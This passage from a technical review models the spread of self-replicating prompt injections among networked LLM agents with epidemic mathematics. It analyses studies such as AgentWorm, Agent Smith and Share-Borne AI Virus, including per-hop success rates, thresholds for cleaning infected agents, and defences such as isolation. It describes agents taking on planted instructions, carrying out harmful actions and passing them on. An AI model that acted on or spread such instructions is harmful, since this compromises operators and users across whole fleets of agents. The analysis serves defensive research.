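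Because of this mechanism, the SIS model also has a zero threshold on scale-free networks with exponents above 3, where the mean squared degree is finite and the 2001 formula predicts a threshold above zero. *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions* (Chatterjee and Durrett, 2009) proves this for random networks in which every node has at least three connections. In the proof, hubs hold the infection for a very long time and reinfect one another when one loses it. The infected share can still be very small. For an exponent of 4, the paper's bounds put it roughly between λ³ and λ⁵, ignoring constant factors. At λ = 0.1, that is between one node in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand.

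If a hub cannot be infected again after its removal, it cannot act as a permanent source. Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002), derived the threshold for the SIR model in terms of the transmissibility. This is the chance that an infected node infects a given neighbour at any time before its removal, and its critical value is

T_c = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

The subtraction excludes the connection through which the infection arrived, because it leads back to a node that is already infected. T_c is zero for exponents up to 3 and above zero for larger ones. Even small hubs lower the threshold. In Newman's example, nodes have 1.8 connections on average and few have far more than ten, but the threshold is 0.329 instead of the 0.558 predicted by a model without a network.

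Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated the SIR case with an exponent of 4.5. Their results fitted a threshold of about 0.31, whereas 1/Λ would have been between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on network size. The eigenvalue Λ can therefore greatly overstate the danger from hubs that defenders patch permanently. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras were responding to *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010), which had claimed a few months earlier that 1/Λ is the threshold for practically every epidemic model in the literature.

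Newman's method also needed correction, because it treats transmission along each connection as independent, when a node that stays infected for longer is more likely to infect all its neighbours. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* shows that his equivalence between epidemics and random networks fails when the duration of infection varies, and *Disentangling epidemics and percolation* (2026) examines what remains of it. The correction changes the chance that a single seed starts an epidemic, but not the threshold, which depends only on the average number of transmissions.

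The SI model has no threshold for hubs to remove, but hubs affect how fast an outbreak grows. Barthélemy, Barrat and colleagues (2004) found in *Velocity and hierarchical spread of epidemic outbreaks in scale-free networks* that outbreaks grow faster when the number of connections varies more between nodes. The infection reaches the hubs first, then spreads to nodes with progressively fewer connections. In an infinite scale-free network with an exponent of 3 or less, it would spread almost instantly.

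### Hubs that can make only a few attempts at a time

Instant spread is possible in that model only because an infected node can try all its neighbours at once. The other models above also assume this, so a hub with 1,000 connections makes 500 times as many attempts per day as a node with two. The assumption is reasonable for an email virus that sends itself to every name in an address book. A copying agent has to work through each attempt with a language model, so extra connections give it more targets but no more time to try them.

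Two papers replaced the assumption with a limit. In Yang, Wang and colleagues (2007), *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity*, every infected node makes A contacts per time step, whatever its degree, and chooses among its neighbours at random. The paper uses the SIR model. Yang, Ren and colleagues, in *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity*, did the same for the SIS model. A hub is still k times as easy to infect as a node with one connection, but once infected it spreads no faster than any other node. Degree then enters the calculation once instead of twice and cancels out. While infections are rare, the infected fraction I follows

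dI/dt = (λA − 1)I,

where λ is now the rate of infection per contact divided by the removal rate. The threshold in both models is

λ_c = 1/A.

In simulations with 2,000 nodes, the threshold was the same on random and scale-free networks, and it did not change with the exponent or the mean degree. The growth rate λA − 1 does not depend on the degrees either, so hubs no longer speed up early growth. Hubs are still infected first, which is one reason to protect them before other nodes.

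In a network with a mean degree of 6 and a mean squared degree of 600, the threshold is 6/600 = 0.01 if an infected node tries to infect all its neighbours in each time step. If it tries only one, A is 1 and the threshold is 1, a hundred times higher.

The limited model reduces to the formula for slow agents when one time step is the attempt time T and all neighbours are vulnerable. Then λ = pL/T, and with one attempt at a time, λ > 1 is the same condition as the earlier R0 > 1. In the earlier illustration, the threshold lifetime was 2.5 hours when every target was vulnerable. A threshold of λ = 0.01 would reduce this to 1.5 minutes, far less than one attempt takes. The model that gives such a low threshold allows this because in it an attempt can succeed at any moment and a hub can make hundreds of attempts at once.

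An agent that can run several attempts in parallel falls between the two cases. If each infected node tries up to c neighbours at once, the second factor of k in the calculation becomes the smaller of k and c. The table shows the result for a network with the same two averages, in which one node in 100 has about 242 connections and the others have about 3.6.

| Most attempts at once | Threshold λ_c |
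| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.024 |
| No limit | 0.010 |

If each node can make up to ten attempts at once, the threshold is about the same as in a network where every node has six connections and tries them all. Hubs lower the threshold substantially only if they can work on dozens of targets at once. The values in the table also depend on the assumption that parallel attempts don't slow one another down.

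If servers with more connections also have more GPUs, their capacity grows with their degree, and some of the effect found in 2001 returns. But an infected hub with no GPU adds targets without adding computing power.

The limited model also has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues note that 1/A is wrong for networks such as grids, where all connections are local, because infected nodes soon surround one another. A low-degree node also wastes some of its attempts on the neighbour that infected it. Newman's SIR equations quantify this effect when a node's chance of infecting a given neighbour is inversely proportional to its degree, so that every infected node transmits the infection along its connections B times on average. An epidemic then requires B to exceed z/(z − 1), where z is the mean degree. With a mean degree of 6, the threshold is 1.2 instead of 1. Newman concluded that such a disease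 could never spread, because a node with a single connection cannot transmit it more than once. But if every node has at least two connections, B can exceed 1.2.

When an infection spreads through messages, a popular agent can reach all its contacts at once, because a forum post takes the same effort whether ten or ten thousand others read it. The limit is instead how much each agent reads. Suppose each agent reads A items per time step, chosen at random from its contacts. A hub's posts reach many readers, but the hub reads no more than any other agent, so it is no easier to infect. Degree again enters the calculation only once, and the threshold is again 1/A. Hubs would lower the threshold as they do in the 2001 model only if the most widely read agents also read the most.

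*Traffic-driven Epidemic Spreading in Finite-size Scale-Free Networks* (Meloni, Arenas and Moreno, 2009) models infections that travel with data traffic. In this model, the threshold depends on how unevenly traffic passes through the nodes, not directly on their degrees. When nodes can deliver only a limited amount of traffic, congestion slows the infection and caps the number of nodes it reaches.

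### Contacts that change over time

A fixed network poorly describes agents that talk to different partners every hour. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras think their own result, a zero threshold for exponents above 3, has limited practical interest because real contacts change quickly and the threshold is then above zero.

Perra and colleagues (2012) introduced a model of short-lived contacts in *Activity driven modeling of time varying networks*. Each agent has an activity a, the rate at which it becomes active. *Time-varying networks approach to social dynamics* (2016) describes the model in detail. Active agents start interactions that last for a short, fixed time. In the simplest version, an active agent contacts m others at random. A very active agent would look like a hub if a month of its contacts were added up, though it never has many at once.

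The threshold follows from two equations. Let I be the infected fraction, let Θ now be the total activity of the infected agents divided by the size of the population, and let p be the chance that a contact passes the infection on. If either side can infect the other, and time is again measured in infectious lifetimes, then early in an outbreak

dI/dt = −I + pm(⟨a⟩I + Θ)

dΘ/dt = −Θ + pm(⟨a²⟩I + ⟨a⟩Θ).

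In each bracket, the first term covers contacts that susceptible agents start and the second covers contacts that infected agents start. The infection grows if

pm(⟨a⟩ + √⟨a²⟩) > 1.

Differences in activity lower this threshold, but less than differences in degree do in a fixed network, because the formula uses only the square root of the mean squared activity. Suppose agents have six contacts on average during an infection and start half of them. If all are equally active, p must exceed 0.167. If their activity is as uneven as the degrees in the example above, p must exceed 0.066. The threshold in the fixed network was 0.01.

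If the infection passes only from the agent that starts the contact to the one it chooses, the threshold condition becomes pm⟨a⟩ > 1. Differences in activity between agents then don't affect the threshold, because very active agents infect more others but are no more likely to be infected themselves. This applies to a copying agent that picks its targets at random, and it applied to Code Red. Some machines infected by Code Red had faster connections than others, but only the average speed affected R0.

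The same reasoning applies to fixed networks in which connections run one way. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a review by Newman, notes that the networks over which computer viruses spread are normally directed, unlike most human contact networks. For example, one person can be in another's address book without having that person in their own. If k_in is the number of nodes that can infect a given node and k_out is the number it can infect, the threshold becomes ⟨k⟩/⟨k_in·k_out⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean of k_in, which equals the mean of k_out. Hubs lower the threshold to the extent that the same nodes have both high k_in and high k_out. A public web server that everybody can reach but that can open connections to few other machines does little to lower it.

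### Which networks would agents spread over?

The scale-free results don't apply to an agent that tries random addresses on the internet, because it doesn't follow a network of contacts. They also don't apply to a small network without internal barriers, such as Guan and colleagues' network, where every machine had the same degree. Dividing such a network into segments would lower most machines' degrees and could leave the few machines that connect the segments as hubs.

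Address books and email contacts form networks with hubs. Chakrabarti and colleagues calculated the largest eigenvalue, Λ, for several networks, two of them from email. The table compares 1/Λ with the threshold that would apply if every node had the mean degree.

| Network | Nodes | Mean degree | Threshold if all degrees were equal | Threshold 1/Λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random network | 256 | 7.7 | 0.130 | 0.115 |
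| Connections between internet operators' networks | 11,461 | 5.7 | 0.175 | 0.013 |
| Email to and from staff at the company Enron | 33,696 | 21.5 | 0.047 | 0.008 |
| Email within a research institution | 1,049 | 70.6 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Hubs lower the threshold by a factor of thirteen in the network of internet operators and by a factor of more than five in the Enron data, but by only about 15% in the research institution. Part of the difference probably comes from how the data were collected. The Enron data are messages from the accounts of 151 employees, so those employees appear with all their contacts and most other people with only a few. The institution's data cover only internal email. Both email networks connect two people if they exchanged email, regardless of how often or in which direction. The threshold calculations also assume that an infected node tries all its contacts at once.

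Researchers dispute whether such networks are scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly 1,000 network data sets from many fields. They found no direct or indirect evidence of scale-free structure in 43% of the data sets, and concluded that scale-free networks are rare. The evidence was somewhat stronger for some biological and technological networks.

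Critics replied that the tests were too strict. Voitalov and colleagues allowed the power law to fail at low degrees and concluded that scale-free networks are definitely not rare. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that standard statistical tests can wrongly reject a power law when the degrees of connected nodes are related. It instead compares samples of different sizes from the same network, a method from physics, and finds that many networks scale as a power law would predict.

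This dispute matters mainly for the claim that the threshold falls to zero as a network grows without limit, which requires a power law. For a network of a given size, ⟨k²⟩ or the largest eigenvalue is enough to estimate the threshold, and both can be calculated from the connections without deciding which curve fits best. A network that doesn't follow a power law can still have hubs that lower its threshold tenfold.

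The first measurements of a large network of agents come from Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit where AI agents write the posts and comments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports very uneven activity among 6,159 agents, with a Gini coefficient of 0.84 on a scale from 0, where all agents are equally active, to nearly 1, where one agent does everything. A power law fitted to the activity had an exponent of about 1.70. A power law with an exponent below 2 has an infinite mean, so the fit must break down at some high level of activity.

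*MoltGraph* (2026) covers 11,874 agents over 30 days. The fitted power-law exponents ranged from 1.95 to 2.83, and most values in that range would make the threshold vanish in an infinite network. However, a pure power law fitted the data very poorly, and the paper describes the network only as heavy-tailed. The top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement but only 10–12% of connections. Even if connections were spread evenly within the top 1% and evenly among the rest, the mean squared degree would be about twice the square of the mean. Hubs would therefore lower the threshold in the 2001 model by roughly half or more. The actual effect may be much larger, but it can't be determined from these shares alone.

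A third study, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), found an average of 4.2 connections per agent and an average distance of 3.4 steps between agents, and concludes that information can spread rapidly. Its density figure implies that the network analysed had only a few hundred agents, a small part of the forum. The short distances also mean only that an infection would need few steps to cross the network. They don't measure how likely each step is.

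These networks record comments, which are not the same as infectious contacts. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), for example, a comment creates a connection from the commenter to the author of the post. The commenter has presumably read the post, and the author may read the comment, so an instruction could pass either way, much as in the two-way version of the activity-driven model. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the number of interactions an agent starts varies especially widely, while the distribution of interactions received falls off more steeply. A small group of agents starts an exceptionally large number of interactions, and these agents probably both read and write far more than the others. They would be easy to infect and effective at infecting others, a combination that lowers the threshold.

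However, the hubs may change over time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) analysed 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments from the forum's launch to 8 February 2026, and found no stable set of central agents in the daily networks. A fixed network built from a month of comments would therefore exaggerate how long any one hub could keep reinfecting its neighbours, so a model with changing contacts is a better starting point.

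A larger gap in the data is that these networks omit agents that read a post without replying. Reading alone can be a contact under Wu and colleagues' definition, so a widely read post could expose thousands of agents but leave only a handful of connections in the comment data. Estimating a forum's threshold would require logs of what each agent read, how many items it read per session and how often it acted on them.

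## What do models of instructions passing between agents predict?

Researchers have modelled message-borne infections without such logs. They measure how often an agent takes up an instruction, assume how often agents meet and how fast infections end, and calculate the rest. The predictions depend at least as much on the assumptions as on the measurements.

### Agents that chat in random pairs

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, studied a population of agents that chat in rounds. In each round, half of the agents, chosen at random, put a question to a partner from the other half. An infected questioner infects a clean answerer with probability β, answerers never infect questioners, and each infected agent recovers with probability γ per round. If c is the fraction of agents carrying the infection, then

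dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

This is the SIS model with an infection rate of β/2, because an infected agent asks the questions in only half of its chats. R0 is therefore β/(2γ). The infection dies out if β is 2γ or less, and otherwise settles at

c* = 1 − 2γ/β.

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, R0 is 4 and 75% of agents carry the infection in the long run. Carriers don't always behave harmfully. If each does so in 95% of rounds, about 71% of agents behave harmfully at any given time.

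The number of rounds needed to infect a population grows only with the logarithm of its size. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with perfect transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. Their equation slightly overestimates the speed of spread because it treats rounds as continuous time. In whole rounds, infections grow on average by a factor of at most 1.5, since only half of the infected agents are questioners, so a thousandfold increase takes 17 rounds.

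They also ran simulations with real models, in which up to a million agents used LLaVA-1.5, a small model that handles images and text. Nearly all the agents behaved harmfully after 27 to 31 rounds. The million-agent simulation started with 1,024 infected agents to save computing time, although the paper presents it as an outbreak from a single agent. Starting from one would have taken at least 17 more rounds. In simulations with 256 agents that did start from one, the infection had reached 90% of the agents after 15 to 17 rounds.

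A simulated agent recovered when newer items pushed the infectious one out of its fixed-length memory. In one test, cutting the memory from ten items to two slowed the spread but did not stop it, and 90% of agents were behaving harmfully after about 23 rounds instead of 18. A constant γ fits this kind of recovery poorly. With a two-item memory and perfect transmission, the first infected agent would cause about two new infections before losing the item, so R0 would be about 2 and the SIS formula would predict an endemic level of 50%. The simulation went above 90% because infected agents kept receiving the item again from others before losing it, so recovery became rarer as the infection spread.

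Gu and colleagues report that their theory fits simulations in which agents followed preset values of β and γ. This fit confirms that they solved the equation correctly, but not that real agents recover at a constant rate.

They left open how a practical defence could bring β down to 2γ. *Cowpox* (2025) proposes a harmless item that spreads in the same way as the infectious one and displaces it. The paper proves that this item clears every infected agent given enough rounds. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that this cure makes the agents' responses nearly identical, because they all keep retrieving the same item. In their alternative, each agent checks its own memory for signs of infection and deletes the cause. In their simulations, this cut the highest share of agents ever infected from over 95% to below 5.47%.

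Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Infections followed a logistic curve and reached every agent after about 5 turns in the smallest town and 11 in the largest. Exponential growth would produce this pattern, since five times as many agents need only a few more turns, but Lee and Tiwari take the lower number of turns per agent in larger towns as a sign that the infection spreads more efficiently there. With a different setting for how agents recalled earlier conversations, the number infected quickly fell to zero. The two settings probably lie on opposite sides of the epidemic threshold, but the curves don't show how far either setting is from it.

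### The AgentWorm projection

*AgentWorm* applies the SIS model to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents that can message one another. The paper reports an overall success rate of 63% across 2,250 trials, 450 for each of five language models. Rates for individual models range from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

The other inputs are assumptions. The projection covers 40,000 agents, and each infected agent contacts k = 5 others per cycle of interaction. Operators find and clean a fraction δ (delta) of the infected agents per cycle, either 5% or 50%, and cleaned agents can catch the infection again. With p as the success rate, the formulas are:

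β = ln(1 + kp)

γ = −ln(1 − δ)

R0 = β/γ

x* = 1 − γ/β

The logarithms turn changes per cycle into continuous rates. Without cleaning, one infected agent would become 1 + kp infected agents after a cycle. Cleaning leaves a fraction 1 − δ of them. The formulas therefore avoid the small error in the *Agent Smith* equation.

For Kimi-K2.5, kp is 5 × 0.40 = 2, so β is ln 3, or 1.10 per cycle. Cleaning 5% of infections per cycle gives a γ of 0.051, and so the R0 of about 21 and the endemic level of 95% mentioned in the first section. Cleaning 50% gives a γ of 0.69, an R0 of 1.6 and an endemic level of 37%. A calculation in whole cycles instead of continuous rates, with several contacts with the same agent counted as at most one infection, gives similar endemic levels of about 95% and 34%.

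| Success rate p | R0, 5% cleaned | Endemic level, 5% cleaned | R0, 50% cleaned | Endemic level, 50% cleaned | Share cleaned per cycle at which R0 = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 (Kimi-K2.5) | 21 | 95% | 1.6 | 37% | 67% |
| 0.63 (all five models) | 28 | 96% | 2.1 | 51% | 76% |
| 0.84 (MiniMax-M2.5) | 32 | 97% | 2.4 | 58% | 81% |

The difference between the most and least resistant models matters little when operators clean 5% per cycle, because both are so far above the threshold that nearly every agent is infected. The population size of 40,000 affects how long the infection takes to reach its endemic level, but not R0 or the level itself.

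### Can cleaning alone stop the spread?

*AgentWorm* concludes that cleaning alone cannot stop the spread. Its own formulas support a narrower conclusion. R0 equals 1 when (1 + kp)(1 − δ) = 1, which means that

δ = kp/(1 + kp).

If each infected agent makes five contacts per cycle, the infection dies out once operators clean more than 67% of infections per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, or 81% for MiniMax-M2.5. With one contact per cycle, the threshold is between 29% and 46%, so cleaning 50% is enough for every model tested. The projection shows only that cleaning 50% is not enough at five contacts per cycle.

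In the paper's formulas, operators can clean a new infection before it has spread to anyone. The paper's conclusion would hold if every infected agent instead completed a full cycle of contacts before anyone could clean it, because R0 would then be kp/δ, which can't fall below kp. For Kimi-K2.5, even cleaning every infected agent at the end of its first full cycle would leave R0 at 2 and about a third of the population infected. Cleaning agents partway through a cycle could lower both figures.

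Whether operators could act that fast depends on how long a cycle lasts, and *AgentWorm* gives no clock time. At a cleaning rate of 5% per cycle, an infection lasts about 20 cycles on average. That could be 20 minutes in a busy group chat or almost three weeks among agents that exchange messages once a day. Cleaning two thirds of infections per cycle would be very hard in the group chat but might be routine among the slower agents.

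The growth per cycle, kp, which the paper also labels R0, can be below the threshold when an infection spreads and above it when an infection dies out. With one contact per cycle and a success rate of 63%, kp is 0.63, but if operators clean only 5% of infections per cycle, β/γ is 9.5 and almost 90% of agents end up infected. With five contacts and a success rate of 40%, kp is 2, but the infection dies out if operators clean 70% of infections per cycle.

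An earlier version of the paper had the same problem. It assumed no cleaning and projected that an infection with a kp of 0.645 would reach the whole population in about 50 cycles, even though it described this value as an R0 below 1. Without cleaning, the model is a susceptible-infected (SI) model, which has no epidemic threshold.

### Who meets whom

The projection assumes that all agents mix uniformly and that an infected agent meets five new ones in every cycle. An infection that lasts 20 cycles therefore exposes about 100 different agents, which is how R0 can reach 21. If an agent always exchanged messages with the same five others, it could infect at most four of them, since the fifth infected it. The average would be about 1.6 if agents that resisted once kept resisting. Both figures leave out agents that catch the infection again after cleaning. With fixed contacts, stopping the spread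 would take much less cleaning.

Nobody measured the figure of five contacts per cycle, and the result depends on it as strongly as on the success rate, because the formulas use only the product of the two, kp. Kimi-K2.5 agents need 2.5 contacts per cycle to sustain the infection if operators clean half of the infections per cycle, but only one contact every seven or eight cycles if operators clean 5%.

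Uniform mixing also leaves out the hubs discussed in the previous section and differences in how much each agent spreads. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which counted transmissions, 43% of the agents infected in the first part of the simulation infected nobody. The agents' chances of resisting are also not independent if they all run the same model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that 12 of 15 academic trading systems built on language models use the GPT-4 family, and that one weakness can then be exploited in all of them. A success rate averaged across five models is therefore a poor estimate for a population that mostly runs one model.

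*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists similar ways in which real fleets of agents violate the assumptions behind the threshold. For example, they share login credentials, change their connections and face defenders who adapt. The paper's version of the R0 formula splits the success rate into the probabilities of delivery, uptake and persistence. It presents its worked values as illustrations of the formula, not as predictions.

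*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether the SIS equation describes language model agents, using the spread of alarm, an emotional state rather than an instruction, in a simulated evacuation shelter where agents moved freely. The SIS model fitted the share of alarmed agents better than the SIR model did, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points compared with 13. But neither model could reproduce both phases of the outbreak with a single pair of values for β and γ. A version of SIS in which repeated exposures reinforce one another fitted no better, so a need for several exposures does not seem to explain the shortfall. A projection that uses the same rates from the first infection to the endemic level, as *AgentWorm* does, could therefore get one of the two phases wrong.

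### Which success rate belongs in the model?

*AgentWorm* counted a trial as a success only if the target kept the instruction, carried out the harmful action in it and passed the instruction on. An infection can spread without the harmful action. The paper's earlier version, which covered four models, reports the stages separately. Agents running Kimi-K2.5 passed the instruction on in 55% of trials and completed all three stages in 40%. The paper calls agents that pass the instruction on without carrying out the harmful action "asymptomatic carriers". With 50% cleaning, using 55% instead of 40% raises the endemic level from 37% to 48%.

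Gu and colleagues saw something similar in some of their failed outbreaks, where the infectious item still spread rapidly but the agents that carried it stopped producing the harmful output. Anyone who counts only harmful behaviour can therefore mistake a spreading infection for one that has died out. For this reason, *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends estimating separate reproduction numbers for the message, for a lasting change to the agent and for harmful code that runs.

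Retries affect the estimate in the opposite direction. The 40% is the success rate after up to three attempts on each target, so the five contacts per cycle can involve up to 15 attempts. The first-attempt rate for Kimi-K2.5 was 22%. If a cycle allowed only one attempt per contact, the endemic level with 50% cleaning would be about 7%, and the infection would die out once operators cleaned more than 52% per cycle. As in Guan and colleagues' network, attempts on the same target are not independent. If they were, three attempts at 22% would succeed at least once 53% of the time, not the 40% observed.

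Success rates also varied widely around the average. Each model was tested in nine set-ups, with 50 trials in each, and the success rate for Kimi-K2.5 ranged from 16% to 74%. A real infection would probably spread under one set-up at a time. The cleaning threshold for Kimi-K2.5 would be 44% at the lowest success rate and 79% at the highest. The statistical error on the average is small by comparison, at about 5 percentage points either way.

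Wu and colleagues measured a similar one-step rate in a different setting. They gave agents unfinished work in which an earlier agent had been about to take a prohibited action, and checked whether the recipient took it. Depending on the model, recipients did so in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. With only 20 scenarios per model, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 64%. The experiment also ended with the recipient's action, so it can't show how often recipients would have passed the problem on.

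### Success over several hops

The projection applies one success rate to every generation, but *AgentWorm*'s own tests suggest that the rate can fall. The earlier version followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. When the instruction passed between agents as an unchanged file, chains averaged 4.1 hops in one condition and 4.8 in another, with success rates of 86% and 96% per hop. When each agent had to paraphrase the instruction, the wording grew vaguer and chains averaged 3.0 hops, with a success rate of 74% per hop.

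The last two figures also imply that early hops succeeded more often than later ones. Thirty chains averaging three hops had about 90 successful hops. At a 74% success rate, that implies about 30 failures, so almost every chain must have broken before completing the fifth hop. If every hop had had a 74% chance of success, about seven of the 30 chains would have completed all five hops, and the average length would have been 2.2 hops rather than three.

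If this decline continued, an infection that relied on rewriting could start with an R0 far above 1 and still die out after a few generations. *Mind Viruses* gives another reason not to rely on one-hop rates. Instructions that spread well when the first infected agent could reach everyone often failed when they had to pass through an intermediary. However, each chain in *AgentWorm* followed a single line of descent. In a population where every infected agent makes dozens of contacts, some copies might stay intact much longer than average, and the chains don't measure how often that would happen.

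### Caveats and the effect of isolation

*AgentWorm* predicts that real infections will spread more slowly than in its tests, with lower success rates per hop. All the test agents ran on one physical machine and communicated through a simulated message channel. Real channels carry other traffic that competes for an agent's attention, and people reading them may notice a suspicious request and step in. Some operators also restrict what their agents may do, and messaging platforms limit or filter messages. The paper doesn't estimate how much these factors would lower p or k.

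The tests support one of the projection's assumptions, that infections rarely end on their own. In all 90 trials that checked for persistence, the infection was still present after five restarts. Operators would therefore have to remove infections, and the projection's cleaning rates of 5% and 50% are hypothetical.

The paper's most effective defence reduces p instead. Turning on the framework's built-in isolation, which separates an agent from its own configuration, cut the success rate to zero. If every agent ran this way, R0 would be zero regardless of how many contacts agents had or how slowly operators cleaned up.

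Partial adoption would help too, because contacts with isolated agents don't spread the infection. With five contacts and half of infections cleaned per cycle, isolating just over 50% of agents would stop the spread among Kimi-K2.5 agents, and isolating 76% would stop it among MiniMax-M2.5 agents. With only 5% cleaned per cycle, the required shares rise to about 97% and 99%. *AgentWorm* surveyed publicly available configurations and found none with the controls that break the cycle of infection switched on. Operators who publish their settings may not be typical, but the survey suggests that most agents of this kind ran without the protection that worked best in the tests.

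## What spread has been observed in populations of agents?

Researchers can let an infection run through a population of agents and record which agent infected which, rather than projecting a reproduction number from a success rate. The most detailed record comes from simulations with 30 agents each. Other experiments measured single steps in the spread, and reports on deployed agents rarely show where an infection came from.

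### Counting infections from a transmission tree

A transmission tree is a diagram of an outbreak that links each case to the cases it caused. For human diseases, according to *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, investigators usually reconstruct the tree from contact tracing and interviews, sometimes aided by genome sequencing. In a simulation, the logs record what each agent read and when.

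The reproduction number is the average number of new infections each case causes. *Epidemic reproduction numbers in spatial networks* (2026) calculates it for each generation by dividing the number of cases in the next generation by the number in the current one. If a seed infects three agents and those three infect six more in total, the reproduction number is 3 for the first generation and 2 for the second.

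The choice of cases to average over matters a great deal. Every infected agent except the seeds has exactly one line leading into it, so a tree with N cases and S seeds has N − S transmissions. The average over the whole tree is therefore

(N − S)/N = 1 − S/N,

which is always below 1, even if the infection reached everybody. With three seeds and 30 cases it is 0.9. Only early cases, which met a mostly uninfected population, can show whether the infection began above the threshold.

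Late cases pull the average down because most of their contacts are already infected and the record may end before they can spread the infection. Both problems arise quickly in a small population. In a population of 30 agents, an infection that starts with one agent and has a reproduction number of 2 would run out of new agents to infect within four generations.

### Thirty assistants that share files

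*Share-Borne AI Virus* simulates people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistants never message one another, so an infection can pass only through the files their users exchange. An assistant counts as infected once a language model judges that it has saved the infection's goal to its memory or written it into a file. A stricter definition also requires the assistant to keep enough of the instruction to spread it further. In the large simulations, the infection counts under the two definitions never differed by more than two agents.

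Each large simulation had 30 assistants, three seed files and about 190 tasks spread over as many as 60 time steps. A fixed schedule determined which assistant read or wrote which file, and when. The researchers built three such populations and ran each once with each of four language models, for 12 runs in total. They attributed each infection to the last file the assistant had read that was either a seed or came from an infected assistant. They could check that file in 24 cases, and it carried the infection in 23 of them.

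| Model | Share of agents infected | New infections per case, infected by step 15 | Number of those cases | New infections per case, infected in steps 16–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | 19 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 25 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 30 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 29 | 0.68 |

Across all 12 runs, early cases caused 1.66 new infections on average, but the samples are small. GPT-5.6 Luna's 19 early cases caused 25 infections, which is compatible with a true average from about 0.85 to 1.9, so the true average may not have been above 1. One Kimi-K2.6 agent infected 19 others. Without that agent, Kimi-K2.6's average would fall from 2.1 to about 1.4.

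The early averages are also biased in both directions. Fewer uninfected agents were left while the early cases were still spreading, which lowers the averages. But the schedule gave agents with many readers earlier and more frequent turns, so those agents tended to be infected first. They were better placed to spread the infection than a typical agent, which raises the averages.

A larger problem with using these numbers as R0 is that nothing in the simulation removed infections. About 100% of agents that had stored the infection kept it for as long as the researchers measured, up to 15 steps in the smaller simulations. Each early case could keep spreading until the run ended, after 51 to 55 steps. In a much larger population, a longer run would have produced a higher number, and a deployment that cleaned its agents regularly would have produced a lower one. The estimates of 1.3 to 2.1 new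 infections per early case come from runs of about 50 steps among 30 agents.

These figures also cannot be converted into a speed of spread, because the generation time of about ten steps mainly reflects the schedule, and a step has no fixed length in hours or days.

The set-up favoured spread in several ways. To keep outbreaks from dying out, the researchers arranged the schedule so that at least two separate files could carry the infection to each agent. They had also revised the infecting instruction for each model until it reached a second agent in more than half of their development tests, so the results describe instructions selected for spreading. The instruction also had outside help to stay intact between hops. When they tested another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without that help in smaller populations, one seed infected 21% of assistants on average under the stricter definition.

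Under those conditions, infections in the simulation could spread along a chain of assistants without any direct contact between them. The longest chain passed through eight assistants. Limited exposure was mainly what held back the spread. In 36 smaller populations of 3 to 12 assistants, 69% to 100% of clean assistants that read an infected file became infected, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files they read were infected.

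### When a few agents do most of the spreading

Of the agents infected by step 30, 43% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 62% of the group's transmissions. These figures rise to 53% and 69% when agents infected later are included, partly because those agents had little time left to infect others.

Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005) worked out what such unevenness does to an outbreak in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*. They gave each case its own expected number of new infections, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R and dispersion parameter k. Chance then determines the actual number, which follows a negative binomial distribution with variance R + R²/k. The smaller k is, the more unevenly cases spread the infection. The share that infect nobody is

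(1 + R/k)^(−k),

and the chance q that the line of a single seed eventually dies out is the smallest solution of

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k).

Constant rates of spread and removal correspond to k = 1. The table gives the results of these formulas for an average of 1.66 new infections per case.

| Dispersion k | Cases that infect nobody | Chance that one seed dies out | Relative size of surviving outbreaks |
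| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No variation between cases | 19% | 33% | 1 |
| 0.79 (all 12 runs) | 41% | 64% | 1.9 |
| 0.37 (Kimi-K2.6) | 53% | 77% | 2.9 |
| 0.1 (an estimate for COVID-19) | 75% | 92% | 8 |

The last column follows from the expected number of new cases after a given number of generations, which is the same in every row because R is the same. When spread is more uneven, fewer outbreaks survive, so those that do must be larger on average.

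The value of 0.1 comes from *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, which concludes that about 10% of cases may have caused 80% of infections. For every model, spread among the agents was more even than that. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it was no more uneven than chance would produce, and no agent infected more than three others.

At k = 0.79, three independent seeds would all die out about a quarter of the time, so about three of the 12 runs should have died out, but none did. The schedule is probably why, and because of it, these runs can't be used to estimate how often a real seed would die out.

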